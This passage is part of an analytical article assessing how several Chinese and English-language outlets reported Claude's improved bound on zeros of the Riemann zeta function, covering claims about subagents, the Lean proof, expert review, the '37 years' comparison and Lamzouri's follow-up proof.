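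Yicai's headline credited the 60 subagents with the record, although the article reported that only two of them had the key ideas. APPSO and Huxiu described the full division of labour, including the 30 subagents that failed. Both compared the subagents to a human research team. The comparison fits the division into searchers, referees and writers, but it can suggest more collaboration than there was, because the subagents couldn't see one another's work unless the coordinator passed it on.

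Yicai made the broadest claim in this coverage at the end of its report, where it said that leading AI models can now independently do things people had failed to make progress on for decades. One result is weak evidence for such a general claim. The word "independently" also leaves out Sumner's role in keeping the search going and the earlier work of mathematicians who had removed most of Montgomery's reliance on the Riemann hypothesis.

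### Was the caution in the right place?

*Scientific American* gave the opinions of two experts but didn't mention the Lean proof, the strongest evidence that the theorem was correct. Howlett also didn't mention that Conrey and Goldston had read the paper. The outlets that relied on Anthropic did report these checks, though not always accurately. Wallstreetcn reported that the result had passed expert review, but Anthropic had said only that two experts had examined the paper at short notice.

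APPSO, Huxiu and Channel Insider correctly reported that other mathematicians hadn't yet scrutinized the theorem in the usual way. But Channel Insider went further, calling the result "potentially new" and discussing what would follow "if the proof holds up". Huxiu similarly wrote that the mathematical result still needed testing, while its importance for AI research was more certain.

This misplaced the uncertainty, because a computer had already checked every step and a mistake in the argument was unlikely. In August it was less clear whether the formal statement matched the theorem, whether someone had already published it, and how important other mathematicians would consider it. The significance for AI was less certain than Huxiu suggested, because one successful search doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

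### The claim about 37 years

The comparison of Claude's 25.6 percentage points with the 0.8 that mathematicians had added in 37 years also came from AI寒武纪. Its article gave no source for the comparison, which isn't in Anthropic's post.

The 0.8 figure doesn't follow from the history in the introduction to Claude's paper either. That history gives Conrey's 1989 result only as more than two fifths, and calculating 0.8 requires the exact figure of 40.88%. Somebody must therefore have looked beyond those two accounts, but the article doesn't include that person's name.

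The arithmetic is correct, and mathematicians had themselves described the gains as small. *More than 41% of the zeros of the zeta function* (Bui, Conrey and Young, 2010) raised the record from 40.88% to 41.05% and called this "a modest improvement".

But the comparison counts only progress made with Levinson's method. During the same 37 years, Aryan and then Goldston's group worked out how to calculate Montgomery's sum without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. That work didn't raise the record, because one step was still missing. When Claude supplied that step, the whole gain appeared at once. A reader who sees only 25.6 against 0.8 would think that mathematicians had made almost no progress.

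Huxiu's headline exaggerated the delay more directly, calling the bound dormant for decades, though the article correctly dated the previous record to 2020.

### Live Science's follow-up

The best later article was Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, published on 1 October, which had its own interview with Lamzouri about his shorter proof. He compared Claude to big machines that dig up a treasure at an archaeological site. People usually dig more carefully, he said, because they want to understand how the object came to be there. The comparison gave general readers a reason to care about a second proof of a theorem that a computer had already checked.

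The headline divided the credit strangely, describing Claude's work as a failed attempt that led a mathematician to a breakthrough. Lamzouri's proof was clearer than Claude's and gave two further estimates, but its main constants were the same, and in his own paper he had called Claude's result a "breakthrough". The article's opening was fairer, reporting that Claude had made "a huge leap in progress" on the related problem.
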